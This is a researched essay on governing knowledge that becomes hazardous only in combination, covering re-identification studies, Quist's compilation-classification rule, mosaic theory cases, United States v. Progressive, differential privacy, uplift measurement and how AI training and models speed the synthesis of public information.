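# Governing knowledge that becomes dangerous only when pieces are combined

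## Why harmless facts can become hazardous together

Some information is harmless in separate pieces but becomes dangerous when someone combines them. This problem occurs in military secrecy, medical privacy, biology and now artificial intelligence (AI). It is hard to manage because the people who decide whether to fund, publish or release something usually see only one item.

The simplest example comes from medical privacy. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) describes buying the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. The list included each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Many US states also collected hospital records and passed them on to researchers and companies. These records omitted names but often included ZIP code, birth date and sex. Anyone with both files could use those three fields to match names to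 diagnoses.

Two sexes, five ZIP codes and a century of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations. Cambridge had 54,805 voters, so a voter will usually be the only one with her combination. From 1990 census data, Sweeney estimated that sex, ZIP code and birth date were likely to single out 87% of the US population. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise on the 2000 census and got 63%, which is still far too high to call such records anonymous just because the names have been removed.

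The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these problems their usual name, information hazards. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition covers only true information and does not weigh harms against benefits, so hazardous information can still be well worth publishing. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to a hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist.

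Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by how the information travels. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without the details, and sometimes knowing that a thing is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points to facts that are already public. A person looking for a way to do harm has countless possibilities to search through, and anyone who marks the promising ones shortens the search. Clumsy suppression can have the same effect, since an attempt to hide something suggests that it is worth finding. Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects, which range from spoiled film endings to "development hazards", where progress in a field gives people capabilities with bad consequences. In discussing development hazards, he observes that anyone building a weapon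 would draw on work from several separate disciplines.

His typology has no entry for an information hazard that belongs to a collection but to none of its items alone, which can be called an aggregate hazard. Lewis, Millett and colleagues come close to describing it in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018). Many risks, they write, need several pieces of information, and a single piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown. The piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous, because it removes the most difficulty. That piece may be a technique with many uses rather than an experimental result, or it may be tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and written sources do not convey.

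Aggregate hazards are hard to define separately from hazardous single facts. Suppose ten facts are dangerous together and nine of them are public. The tenth now looks hazardous by itself, and an editor who holds it is right to worry. For many decisions, it makes no difference whether we call this an aggregate hazard or a single fact whose hazard depends on what else people know. The difference matters once all ten facts are public, because a person who picks those ten out of ten thousand and puts them in order still adds to the risk, even though there is nothing left to withhold.

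### Three ways a whole can exceed its parts

The Cambridge example works by association, in which one item shows what another refers to. The voter list contains no medical facts and the hospital file contains no names, so the harm comes from the shared fields that link them. Association is the easiest of the three mechanisms to weaken, because a data holder can make those fields less precise. When Sweeney replaced the ZIP code with the town, the share of people likely to be unique fell from 87% to 53%. With the county, it fell to 18%.

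Completeness works differently, because it reveals a total or a pattern through enough items of the same kind. From a year of a warehouse's delivery notes, a reader can work out how much it holds and when it runs low, whereas one note shows only that a delivery arrived. Completeness also strengthens association. A match between a patient and a voter proves little if half the town is missing from the voter list, since an unlisted neighbour may share the birth date. Sweeney prints a table of twelve patients, six Black and six white, seven men and five women. Neither count looks unusual, but the table has only one white woman. Her general point is that nobody can reliably predict rare combinations from how common each characteristic is separately. Finding them requires looking at the whole table rather than checking one record at a time.

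The third mechanism is expert synthesis, in which someone selects, orders and interprets pieces of information. The pieces can be incomplete and come from unrelated fields. For example, a detective might work out who wrote a set of anonymous posts from a remark about the weather in one and a complaint about an employer in another. Until recently, the amount of work this took protected most people from being identified.

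Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how much that protection has weakened. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own professional profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and gave a summary of what was left to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who advertise their identity are easier to find than people who hide it, so 67% is not an estimate for the average anonymous account. In a more realistic trial on partly redacted interviews with scientists, the agent identified 9 of 33, although the researchers had to judge those matches by hand. They do not think the models noticed anything a skilled investigator would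 have missed, but the search now costs less.

Which safeguards work depends on how a collection becomes hazardous. Blurring a shared field makes association harder, and releasing a sample instead of the full set limits completeness. Neither helps much against expert synthesis, because an expert can work around a gap with another clue. The remaining option is to govern who does the synthesis and with what tools.

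### Research that serves two purposes

In biology the stakes are higher than in privacy, and the harmless and harmful uses of a fact are harder to separate. Dual-use research is done for good ends, but someone could also use its results to do harm. Knowledge about a pathogen that might cause a pandemic helps people design a vaccine, but it could also help someone make a weapon. Lewis and colleagues argue that a great deal of biology is dual-use to some degree and that no clear line separates dangerous facts from safe ones. Much of biology is also incremental, with each result building on earlier ones that are already public.

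Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Some of this work is uncontroversial, such as engineering a bacterium to produce a medicine. The disputed kind makes pathogens more dangerous, for example by making them spread more easily. Defenders say it helps health officials know what to watch for in nature, while critics say the researchers are creating the danger they say they are studying. Both arguments figured in the controversy that began in 2011 over two H5N1 bird flu studies.

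Secrecy also has drawbacks here. Lewis and colleagues describe a botulinum toxin that its discoverers reported in 2013 as new and resistant to existing antitoxins. With the journal's agreement, the discoverers published their findings without the genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from bad actors but also reduced the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually obtained the organism, their results contradicted the claims that the toxin was new and resistant. Withholding the sequence had delayed the discovery that the toxin warranted less caution.

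### What AI training changes

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of AI model that matter for this subject. General-purpose language models, trained mainly on ordinary text, can retrieve and integrate scientific information and help plan experiments. Biological models, trained mainly on biological data, can predict the properties of proteins or genomes and generate new ones.

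Both learn in roughly the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of data, and some practise data filtering, which means removing selected material before the model learns from it. The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, which might turn a general model into one that is good with X-ray images.

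The finished model is a long list of weights. Some developers keep the weights private and let users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models, including by fine-tuning them on data that the original developer left out. A developer who finds a problem in a closed model can change the model or cut off a user, but has no such control over copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

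Pretraining is compilation, the gathering and arranging of existing items from several sources, on an enormous scale. Most developers say little about what they gather, but the Allen Institute for AI's paper *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the pretraining data of an open language model. The data contain about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages, and about 84 million academic documents make up 13.6% of the mix. Nobody selected those documents with a hazardous combination in mind, and there were too many for anyone to read them all and check for one.

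A language model combines association and synthesis. It has learned from the scattered items and can select among them and explain how they bear on a question. A biological model is closer to completeness, because it learns regularities that appear only across a great many examples. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that the type of data used in training is closely tied to what such a model can eventually do. They acknowledge that their case rests partly on the assumption that a model's abilities stay close to the information in its data. If models turn out to generalise well from more limited kinds of data, the paper's scheme for ranking data by risk would need revision.

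Search engines already put the whole public literature within reach of anyone with a browser, but they leave the selecting and interpreting to the user, who may not know what to ask. A model's contribution is measured by its uplift, meaning how much it improves a person's chance of success over what they could do without it. Lermen and colleagues found that models save a large amount of labour in identifying people from their posts. The saving may not be as large in biology, where someone still has to do the laboratory work and tacit knowledge counts for more.

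Most rules direct officials and editors to assess one paper, project or document at a time. According to Lewis and colleagues, US policy on dual-use research in 2018 applied to a project only if the work fell into one of seven categories of experiment and involved an organism on a set list. A reviewer could apply both tests correctly to a hundred projects and learn nothing about what their results reveal together. Secrecy law is a partial exception, because US classification rules let officials classify a compilation of unclassified parts.

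Bloomfield and colleagues note that most AI governance proposals deal with the training process, access to the weights or the model's answers, and that few deal with data before developers get hold of it. More broadly, *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) argues that the safety frameworks leading AI companies write for themselves locate failure in the model, when much of the responsibility lies with the people who supplied the training data, graded the model's answers, or drew up its principles and decided which test results should count as dangerous. This argument comes from the sociology of technology and is not based on an experiment. Testing a finished model still has some merit, because it is one of the few checks that cover the training data as a whole, and it can expose a dangerous ability even if nobody knows which documents produced it.

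### Who can act

Six kinds of people or institutions have a chance to intervene between the first proposal and the released model. In rough order of time:

1. The funder decides whether the work happens at all, and on what conditions.
2. The researcher decides how to do the work and what to write down.
3. The editor decides whether to publish the result, and in what form.
4. The data holder, which might be a hospital or a public database, decides who may have the underlying data and on what terms.
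5. The AI developer chooses the training data and the safeguards, and decides whether to publish the weights.
6. The regulator can place duties on any of the other five, though it often acts after they have.

Some incentives discourage researchers from being cautious. Lewis and colleagues observe that funders increasingly require researchers to make their data public, and universities seldom grant tenure for papers the author chose to withhold. Some funders also ask grantees to consider misuse, so the same researcher may be told both to share data and to consider its misuse.

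Lewis and colleagues want people to judge the hazard before the work begins, where they can foresee it. Once an editor has the manuscript, a public dispute over whether to publish it may draw attention to the information in question. But a funder judging early has to guess what the work will find and what other laboratories will publish in the following years. An AI developer, who comes last, can examine what the combined information makes possible, but by then most of it has been public for years and rival developers have copies too.

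## Deciding whether a collection is hazardous when its parts are not

US officials have argued since at least the 1950s over whether a set of unclassified facts can itself be secret. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear weapons programme, told its classifiers that such a set cannot be secret. The Defense Department thought that it sometimes can be, although a committee the department had appointed in 1956 described classifying such sets as an attempt to do the impossible. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, later took the Commission's side and worked out the argument in detail.

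### Quist's rule

Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, defined a compilation as an orderly arrangement of existing materials gathered from many sources into one document. He set association aside because he agreed that officials may classify it. For example, an ordinary component may become sensitive once a reader learns which weapon it belongs to. His rule therefore does not cover the kind of linking that exposed the Massachusetts hospital records.

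The argument rests on the keystone principle, a Department of Energy rule that officials may not divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified. If a secret photograph were cut into a jigsaw and every piece made public, anyone could put it back together, so at least one important piece has to stay secret. Quist reasoned that if every secret has a classified piece, then a set with no classified piece contains no secret, and officials should leave it unclassified.

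That works only if classifiers have applied the keystone principle correctly, and they can make mistakes. Quist wrote that when unclassified items do add up to a secret, somebody probably made a mistake earlier, and one or more of the items should be classified. To avoid the mistake, a classifier should assume that the reader is highly qualified in the field and already knows all related public information.

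This is reasonable advice for a weapons programme, where the government owns the pieces, but an editor or a database manager usually does not own them. If the pieces have been in libraries for twenty years, it is too late to keep a keystone secret, and Quist's advice amounts to accepting the hazard. He preferred that to classification because protecting what an adversary can collect for itself wastes money and teaches people to take the "secret" stamp less seriously.

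The rule also applies only where the compiler has added no "substantive value", meaning no information of the compiler's own. Quist's test is roughly whether a clerk could have done the job. A clerk could draw a township map from public land records but could not write a chemistry handbook, which requires knowing which published values are reliable. When a compiler adds expert selection or comment, officials assess the addition as they would any new information. They may classify it, or classify the older material because of what the addition reveals about it.

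Quist dealt with association separately and treated expert synthesis as new information. By his test, someone who picks out papers because together they solve a problem has added value, even if she writes nothing herself. He denied only that completeness can make a collection more sensitive than its parts. He could cite the Commission's 1959 guidance in support. One shipping record might reveal a trivial quantity of material while a full set revealed an important total, so the Commission wanted officials to classify enough individual records that nobody could work out the total from the rest.

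Quist considered and rejected an exception for compilations that take a great deal of work. The argument for it was that governments classify technical data a rival could produce for itself, because the rival then has to spend its own scientists' time on it. A Manhattan Project guideline set the threshold for classifying such data at fifteen person-years, so a list that took fifteen person-years of clerical work might deserve the same protection. Quist answered that the guideline concerned expert labour, and that his rule already let officials protect compilations that need expertise. He added that most US courts refused to grant copyright in a compilation just because it took a lot of work, and that trade secret law was similar.

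This seems to be the weakest part of his analysis. Copyright determines who may profit from a work, and the compiler's labour may well be irrelevant to that. But a security officer wants to delay rivals, and a rival who spends fifteen years copying records loses as much time as one who spends them on experiments. Cheap AI labour also weakens the exception, since classifying a list that a model can assemble in an afternoon delays a rival by only an afternoon. It also makes Quist's distinction between clerk and expert less clear, because the same model may do both jobs.

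Quist's other argument is arithmetical. US rules grade secrets by the damage their release would do, and for the sake of argument he gave a Confidential item a score of 1 and Secret and Top Secret items higher scores. An unclassified item scores 0 because, by definition, its release does no damage, so the scores of a collection of unclassified items also add up to 0.

But adding up the harms separately assumes that the items do not interact, which is the point in dispute. The Cambridge voter list and the hospital file were dangerous only in combination. It is also doubtful that each item's harm is zero. Officials often leave an item unclassified because they think the expected damage is too small to act on, and the damage from a hundred such items may add up to enough to justify acting.

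Quist partly conceded this in a footnote. He noted that if officials weigh risks against benefits, the risks of several items may add up while the benefits merely repeat. Suppose ten reports each carry a risk of 1 and a benefit of 3, and the benefit is always that the public learns a programme is on schedule. Each report passes on its own, but releasing all ten carries a risk of 10 for a benefit that is still 3. Quist's other arguments survive this, as he thought. But reviewers of dual-use research routinely weigh risks against benefits, so the footnote matters more to them than the argument it qualifies.

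Quist was willing to add up the damage from items that were already classified. If a Secret item does 100 times the damage of a Confidential one, then a document with a hundred different Confidential items should in theory be Secret. (The items must be different because a hundred passwords to the same computer do little more damage than one.) He still advised against the rule because nobody could apply it in practice. A report with 60 Confidential items and another with 50 would each stay Confidential, but a reader with only that clearance could borrow both and hold enough items to count as Secret. Data holders who approve requests one at a time have the same problem.

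### The missile silos

In the notes, Quist mentions a puzzle that E. Smith published in 1982. Suppose a country has 500 missile silos. The location of any one silo is unclassified, but the list of all 500 locations is secret. Is a list of 23 secret? What about a list of 498, or 499?

The keystone principle rules out the starting position, in which every individual location is public, because officials would then have divided a secret into harmless parts. At least one location therefore has to be secret. But the silos are alike, so officials have no good reason to hide one rather than another. Treating them consistently tends to mean hiding many or all of them.

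An alternative is to set a threshold, but this works only if the threshold is precise and somebody keeps a running total of everything released to anyone. Quist's later chapter, also called *Classification of Compilations of Information*, describes a vague one. Under some guidance on communications security equipment, single inventory reports were unclassified but a "substantially complete" list was classified. That could mean 75%, 85% or 99% of the total. Whoever picks the number makes a new decision about what is secret, and the staff who used the guidance had no authority to do that. Even with a precise limit of 50 silos, ten people could each ask for a different 50 and pool the answers if nobody tracked the total.

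The answer also depends on how the harm grows as more locations are revealed. If each silo is a separate and equally valuable target, revealing 23 of the 500 locations does 23/500 of the harm, and combining them adds none. If an attacker gains only by destroying every silo at once, even 499 locations are not enough, and hiding a single one is worthwhile. If the silos follow a regular pattern, 23 locations may be enough to work out the rest, and withholding the 24th would then be too late. Smith's puzzle can't be solved without knowing which of these cases applies, and for most collections of scientific data nobody knows.

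### The rule now in force

Official policy differs from Quist's. Section 1.7(e) of the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal. The order was still the basis of US classification in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government.

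Quist also let officials classify associations, so the disagreement is mainly about the remedy. He would classify one of the pieces, whereas section 1.7(e) lets officials leave every piece public and classify only the assembled version. Leaving the pieces public keeps them available to people who need them, but an adversary can still assemble them.

In 2008 the Navy told the officials who maintain its classification guides to consider compilations because its networks held so much data. The Federation of American Scientists called classifying compilations disputed and open to misuse, since it involves even more subjective judgment than ordinary classification.

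The order does not cover most biology. It applies only to information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, and it forbids officials to classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. An official must also be able to identify or describe the damage disclosure would do. A university scientist's review of published papers would not normally qualify for classification.

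### Mosaic theory in court

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a US agency's records, but the agency can withhold them if they are properly classified. Agencies sometimes defend a refusal with mosaic theory, the argument that they may withhold individually harmless items because together the items reveal something sensitive. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a lawsuit over government surveillance, an appeals court compared foreign intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces.

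The cases Quist collected depended on small differences of fact. In the first, the Defense Department had published an index of research report titles for years, then began to classify it because the titles together might show where military research was heading. In 1976 a court ordered the department to release every unclassified title, which meant the whole index. Two years later another court let the National Security Council withhold a list of its memoranda, including the unclassified titles. That list was in date order, so a foreign analyst could have seen what worried the White House and when. The court did not decide whether the requester could have the same titles in scrambled order.

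In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a reporter asked for readiness ratings for all 168 major combat units. The Army's own regulation treated a single unit's ratings as unclassified. The trial judge ordered the ratings released, pointing out that different people could request them one unit at a time. The Army insisted that it would have noticed such requests, and it won on appeal, largely because the judges deferred to its generals. By then it had changed its regulation to make a single unit's ratings Confidential, as Quist would have recommended from the start. In a 1987 case, an appeals court accepted that a collection can be classified when its parts are not, but sent the dispute back for more facts, including how many of the withheld entries were already in a catalogue at public libraries.

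David Pozen, now a law professor at Columbia, criticised this line of cases in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He thought the theory basically valid, since adversaries do piece information together, but he objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove, particularly after the attacks of September 2001, and that judges let them. In 2003, for instance, a divided appeals court allowed the Justice Department to withhold the names of people it had detained after the attacks, partly because a full list might help terrorists understand the investigation.

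When an agency claims that an adversary might combine an item with others, the claim is hard to disprove because the agency says it cannot describe the result without giving it away. The item may look trivial, but the theory predicts that. Even if nobody has misused similar items, this one may have been the missing piece. Pozen wanted judges to examine these claims much more closely.

His criticism applies equally to a biologist or an AI developer who wants to restrict a dataset because of what it might reveal in combination. They should at least be able to describe the combination to a colleague in confidence. But a claim that is hard to disprove can still be true, and a reviewer who dismissed every such claim would miss the real hazards.

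Protecting too many of the parts is also a danger. In June 2026 the Defense Department proposed a legal provision, *Treatment Under Freedom of Information Act*, that would let the Secretary withhold certain "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not classified. The information would have to reveal vulnerabilities that would probably lead to significant damage or disruption if exploited, and the harm of disclosure would have to be at least as great as the public interest in it. The proposal was not based on mosaic theory, but it would make unclassified items easier to withhold. About forty press, civil liberties and transparency groups objected in *Coalition opposition to the Defense Department’s proposal to exempt controlled unclassified information* (2026), arguing that the department can already classify anything truly dangerous and that the category includes safety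 reports on military housing.

### United States v. Progressive

Information about nuclear weapon design comes under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts it from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used the Act to stop a magazine from printing an article that, according to its author, came entirely from public sources.

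Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training and no security clearance, had spent months reading published material and interviewing people about the hydrogen bomb. He and his editors at *The Progressive*, a political monthly, wanted to show that secrecy about the bomb stifled public debate and hid little from anyone determined to learn about it. A professor who had seen a draft of his article sent it to the Department of Energy. The editors refused to remove the parts the department considered secret, and the government sued.

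Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. American courts rarely forbid publication in advance. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different because the Pentagon Papers concerned past events and because the Atomic Energy Act specifically authorised an injunction.

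The government denied that everything in the article was public. It also argued that public information can become restricted when someone collects and synthesises it, if the result threatens the country with immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since only a state could build such a weapon. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country move faster by steering it away from approaches that don't work, an effect now called uplift. He chose to risk damaging free speech by wrongly ruling against the magazine, because wrongly ruling against the government might lead to nuclear annihilation.

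During the case, more of the supposed secret came out. A researcher for the defence found relevant reports on the open shelves of a government laboratory's library. The government replied that it had declassified them by mistake, and in June Warren refused to lift the injunction. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had been following the case, wrote to a US senator with his own account of the subject and sent copies to newspapers. A small Madison paper, *The Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, because the injunction no longer protected a secret. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

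No appeals court ruled on the merits, so it remains unclear whether the US government can lawfully suppress a synthesis of public facts. The injunction delayed publication by about six months. By suing, the government also revealed that an amateur had come close to the truth, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. No one can now check whether Hansen would have written his letter without the lawsuit, or whether some country was waiting for the article, in which case the six months might have mattered.

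### Why privacy has a unit and hazardous knowledge does not

Privacy specialists have made more progress with small disclosures that add up. US medical privacy rules give a hospital two ways to make records anonymous. It can remove eighteen kinds of identifier or have a statistical expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. The first method checks records item by item, like Quist's rule, while the second requires the expert to consider what other information the recipient could get. European law is closer to the second method, because it treats data as personal if someone could identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used.

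A checklist can miss a distinctive combination. Netflix once published the film ratings of about 500,000 subscribers without their names. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), Narayanan and Shmatikov calculated that eight ratings with dates accurate to within two weeks would single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong.

Totals can give people away too. If a firm publishes its monthly payroll for 20 staff, and then for the 19 who remain after one leaves, anyone can subtract one figure from the other and get the leaver's salary. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, proposed a defence that became known as differential privacy. The data holder adds random noise to each published result. Take any two databases that differ only in one person's record, and any set of possible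 results. The noise is sufficient if

P(a result in the set, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(a result in the set, without the record)

and the same holds with the two databases swapped. The number ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, including a person's record can make no outcome more than about 1.11 times as likely, so an observer learns very little about that person.

If one release has a privacy loss of ε₁ and another has ε₂, their combined loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂. Ten releases at 0.1 therefore have a combined loss of at most 1, which raises the factor from 1.11 to 2.72. A data holder can set a limit on the total in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop publishing when releases reach it. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows. Someone still has to choose the limit, and may choose a high one. The US Census Bureau chose 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data, which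 gives a very weak worst-case guarantee.

Nobody has a comparable unit for hazardous knowledge. Differential privacy works because statisticians need averages rather than facts about any one person, so noise can hide each person while leaving the average nearly intact. With a dangerous method, the general finding is the hazard, so noise that hid it from an attacker would also hide it from someone designing a vaccine.

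A budget also needs one data holder who sees every release, but thousands of laboratories and journals publish independently. Even if they all reported to a single office, the office would not know what quantities to add. In differential privacy, the combined loss cannot exceed the sum of the separate losses. The hazard of a complete method can exceed the sum of its parts' hazards, because the parts may be nearly useless until a reader has the last one, and which part is last depends on what the reader already knows.

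### A calculation with five pieces

A simple model still helps if readers don't treat it as a measurement. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a task needs five separate items of information, and a person has a 0.6 chance of obtaining each. If the chances are independent, the chance of obtaining all five is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. If a new tool raises each chance to 0.9, the chance of obtaining all five rises to about 0.59. If someone then withholds one item, reducing the chance of obtaining it to 0.2, the overall chance falls to about 0.13.

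| Chance of each item | Chance of all five, if independent | Highest possible chance, if not independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for all five | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 for all five | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 for four, 0.2 for one | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Because the gains multiply, making each of the five items one and a half times as easy to get made the whole set more than seven times as easy to get. A reviewer who looked at the items separately would have seen only modest improvements. Withholding one item removed most of the gain, but the result of 0.13 was still above the original 0.08 because the other four items remained easier to find.

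The assumption of independence is probably wrong for people, because someone who can find one technical item is more likely to find the next. Suppose that half the population are experts with a 0.9 chance at each item and half are beginners with a 0.3 chance. The average for each item is still 0.6, but the chance that a randomly chosen person gets all five is 0.30 instead of 0.08, and nearly all of it comes from the experts. A beginner's chance is about 0.002. If a tool raised beginners to the expert level, a test that recruited only experts would miss the change, because their item averages would barely move.

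In the extreme case, the same people obtain every item and everyone else obtains none. The chance of obtaining all five then rises only from 0.6 to 0.9, so the first lesson depends heavily on the items being independent. The second lesson depends on it less, because the chance of obtaining all five can't exceed the chance of obtaining the hardest one, however the items are related. If the hardest item has a chance of 0.2, the chance of obtaining all five is at most 0.2.

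That limit disappears if the item has a substitute. Suppose a second way around the missing item works half the time, independently of the first. The chance of getting past that step is then 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6, and the overall chance goes back up to 0.39. Withholding also achieves less when a person can keep trying. Even someone who gets the information may not be able to complete the task, which may also require tacit knowledge.

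### Questions for a reviewer

Someone who has to decide whether to release a dataset can draw some practical questions from all this.

1. What could a person do with the whole dataset that they could not do with any part of it? The reviewer should write the answer down, and keep it confidential if necessary. If nobody can describe the harm, Pozen's objection applies and there is little basis for a restriction.
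2. Does the hazard come from association, completeness or expert synthesis, and does the proposed safeguard suit it?
3. How much is already public, and is it public in this arrangement? Searching a catalogue answers only part of this. Several teams have run experiments in assembling public knowledge to find out what outsiders can reach.
4. What did the compiler add? Dates, rankings and comments on reliability may be more sensitive than the entries themselves. As with the National Security Council's list, it may be possible to release the entries without them.
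5. Which necessary item is hardest to get elsewhere, and is it in this dataset? If it is, does it have a substitute?
6. What has the same institution released before, and could a group of people obtain the full set in instalments? This requires a record of past releases, which many institutions will not have.
7. Who would use the data for good, and would a visible refusal attract the wrong sort of interest?

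The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would settle some of these questions in advance for pathogen data, by ranking the data according to what an AI model could learn from them. Elsewhere, a reviewer has to use judgment, and two careful reviewers may disagree.

### Language models and unclassified material

Officials have begun to worry that language models might reveal secrets by combining unclassified data. At a Pentagon event in February 2024, an audience member asked Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the department's generative AI task force, about this risk. Lugo said several people had already asked him about it that day. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*, he could not officially call it a problem but was fairly confident that it could happen, because people could already combine unclassified data this way before generative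 AI. Models do it faster and with far more material. He also doubted that a reader could tell whether a secret a model appeared to reveal was real. His team was writing a classification guide.

In *Information Environment* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that individually insignificant digital traces of military personnel and equipment can together reveal sensitive or even classified information, and that AI could make combining them faster and more accurate. Nine of the ten military organisations it examined did not train staff consistently on these risks. GAO illustrated the danger with hypothetical scenarios, which Pentagon officials checked for plausibility, so the audit is better evidence of poor preparation than of how often anyone has combined traces this way.

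Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, discussed documents that the government releases on purpose. Klein, a former chair of the federal privacy oversight board, argued that a rival's model might infer secrets from patterns across many redacted documents, and that a release that is safe today may not be safe against next year's model. He opposed drastically cutting what the government publishes, because secrecy erodes public trust. He wanted agencies to test proposed releases first, by having models use the whole collection of released documents to try to infer what is missing. He did not report such a test, and the case for his proposal depends on how well models can make these inferences.

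Official guidance has so far focused on what goes into a model. ISOO (2026) prohibited agency staff from entering classified or controlled unclassified information into AI systems that lack the required protection. The notice has no instructions for cases where a model takes in only unclassified material but produces something sensitive. An official who saw the result could presumably classify it under Section 1.7(e).

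## Measuring what public sources already make possible

A reviewer who decides that a collection is hazardous must judge whether restricting it would help. If a determined person could gather the same material from a library in a week, a restriction delays that person by a week and may delay honest researchers for much longer. The restriction is worth more if gathering the material takes years or if most people who try get it wrong.

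Researchers measure what a source or tool makes possible as uplift. This requires a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of how the same people would have done without that source or tool. Signature Science (2026), a company that designs such tests, quotes a RAND-led paper that defines human uplift studies as measuring AI's effects on human performance "relative to a status quo".

If p₀ is the chance of success without the tool and p₁ is the chance with it, uplift can mean the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀. These measures can disagree about who gains more. As an invented example, suppose a tool raises a beginner's chance from 0.1% to 0.5% and an expert's from 40% to 60%. The beginner gains more by ratio (5 versus 1.5), but the expert gains more by difference (20 percentage points versus 0.4). The effect on the world also depends on how many people try. With the tool, ten thousand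 beginners would have about 40 more successes, and twenty experts would have about four more.

A baseline also has to specify who is attempting the task, for how long, and with what other help. An AI model may give a large uplift over a search engine but almost none over a rival's model that people can already download. A claim of "no significant uplift" therefore means little without a stated comparison.

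### Three searches of the open literature

The most careful early test of public sources began in spring 1964 at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment because officials were worried about which unknown, or "Nth", country would get the bomb next. Robert Selden joined in 1965 and Pipkorn left in 1966.

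The team could get unclassified computing and technical support but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because a committee member's facial expression might have revealed that they were on the right track. The work took three years instead of the one the laboratory had planned. In April 1967 the final design went through a hypothetical test. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told him the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

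Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory hired selectively, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had access to a weapons laboratory's library and computers, and part of their report discusses possible security leaks they had noticed at the laboratory and in the open literature. Nobody built the device. They estimated that a plant to produce the nuclear material would typically cost $60 million and take several hundred people to run, so a country with a good design would still have had the expensive part ahead of it.

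The experiment had no second team with access to secret designs, so it measured a baseline (about three person-years for very good physicists) but could not show how much faster they would have worked with those designs.

The Energy Department partly declassified the summary report in 1995 but withheld the entire bibliography of unclassified publications that the designers had read (National Security Archive, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's*, 2003). Although every item was already public, the selection was sensitive because it would have shown readers which of thousands of publications were useful. Quist's rule allows for this, because he counted expert selection as new information.

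In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate with poor grades, spent a few months designing an atomic bomb from public sources for a term paper. His supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him no secret information and awarded him an A. Dyson later wrote that the design was too sketchy to tell whether it would explode, but that he was frightened by how quickly a twenty-year-old had collected the information. The paper is thus fair evidence of how easily public information could be gathered, but weak evidence that someone could use it to make a weapon. Livermore had a panel of weapons designers assess the earlier design, but no such panel assessed this one. Phillips also had the advantage of a famous physicist to tell him whether the project was worth pursuing.

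During his doctorate at George Mason University in Virginia, Sean Gorman used public records to map the fibre-optic cables that connect American businesses and the industries that depend on them. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2003 that the map had alarmed officials and executives. Richard Clarke, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, suggested that Gorman hand it in, get his grade and burn it. The university agreed to keep the sensitive details out of the published version.

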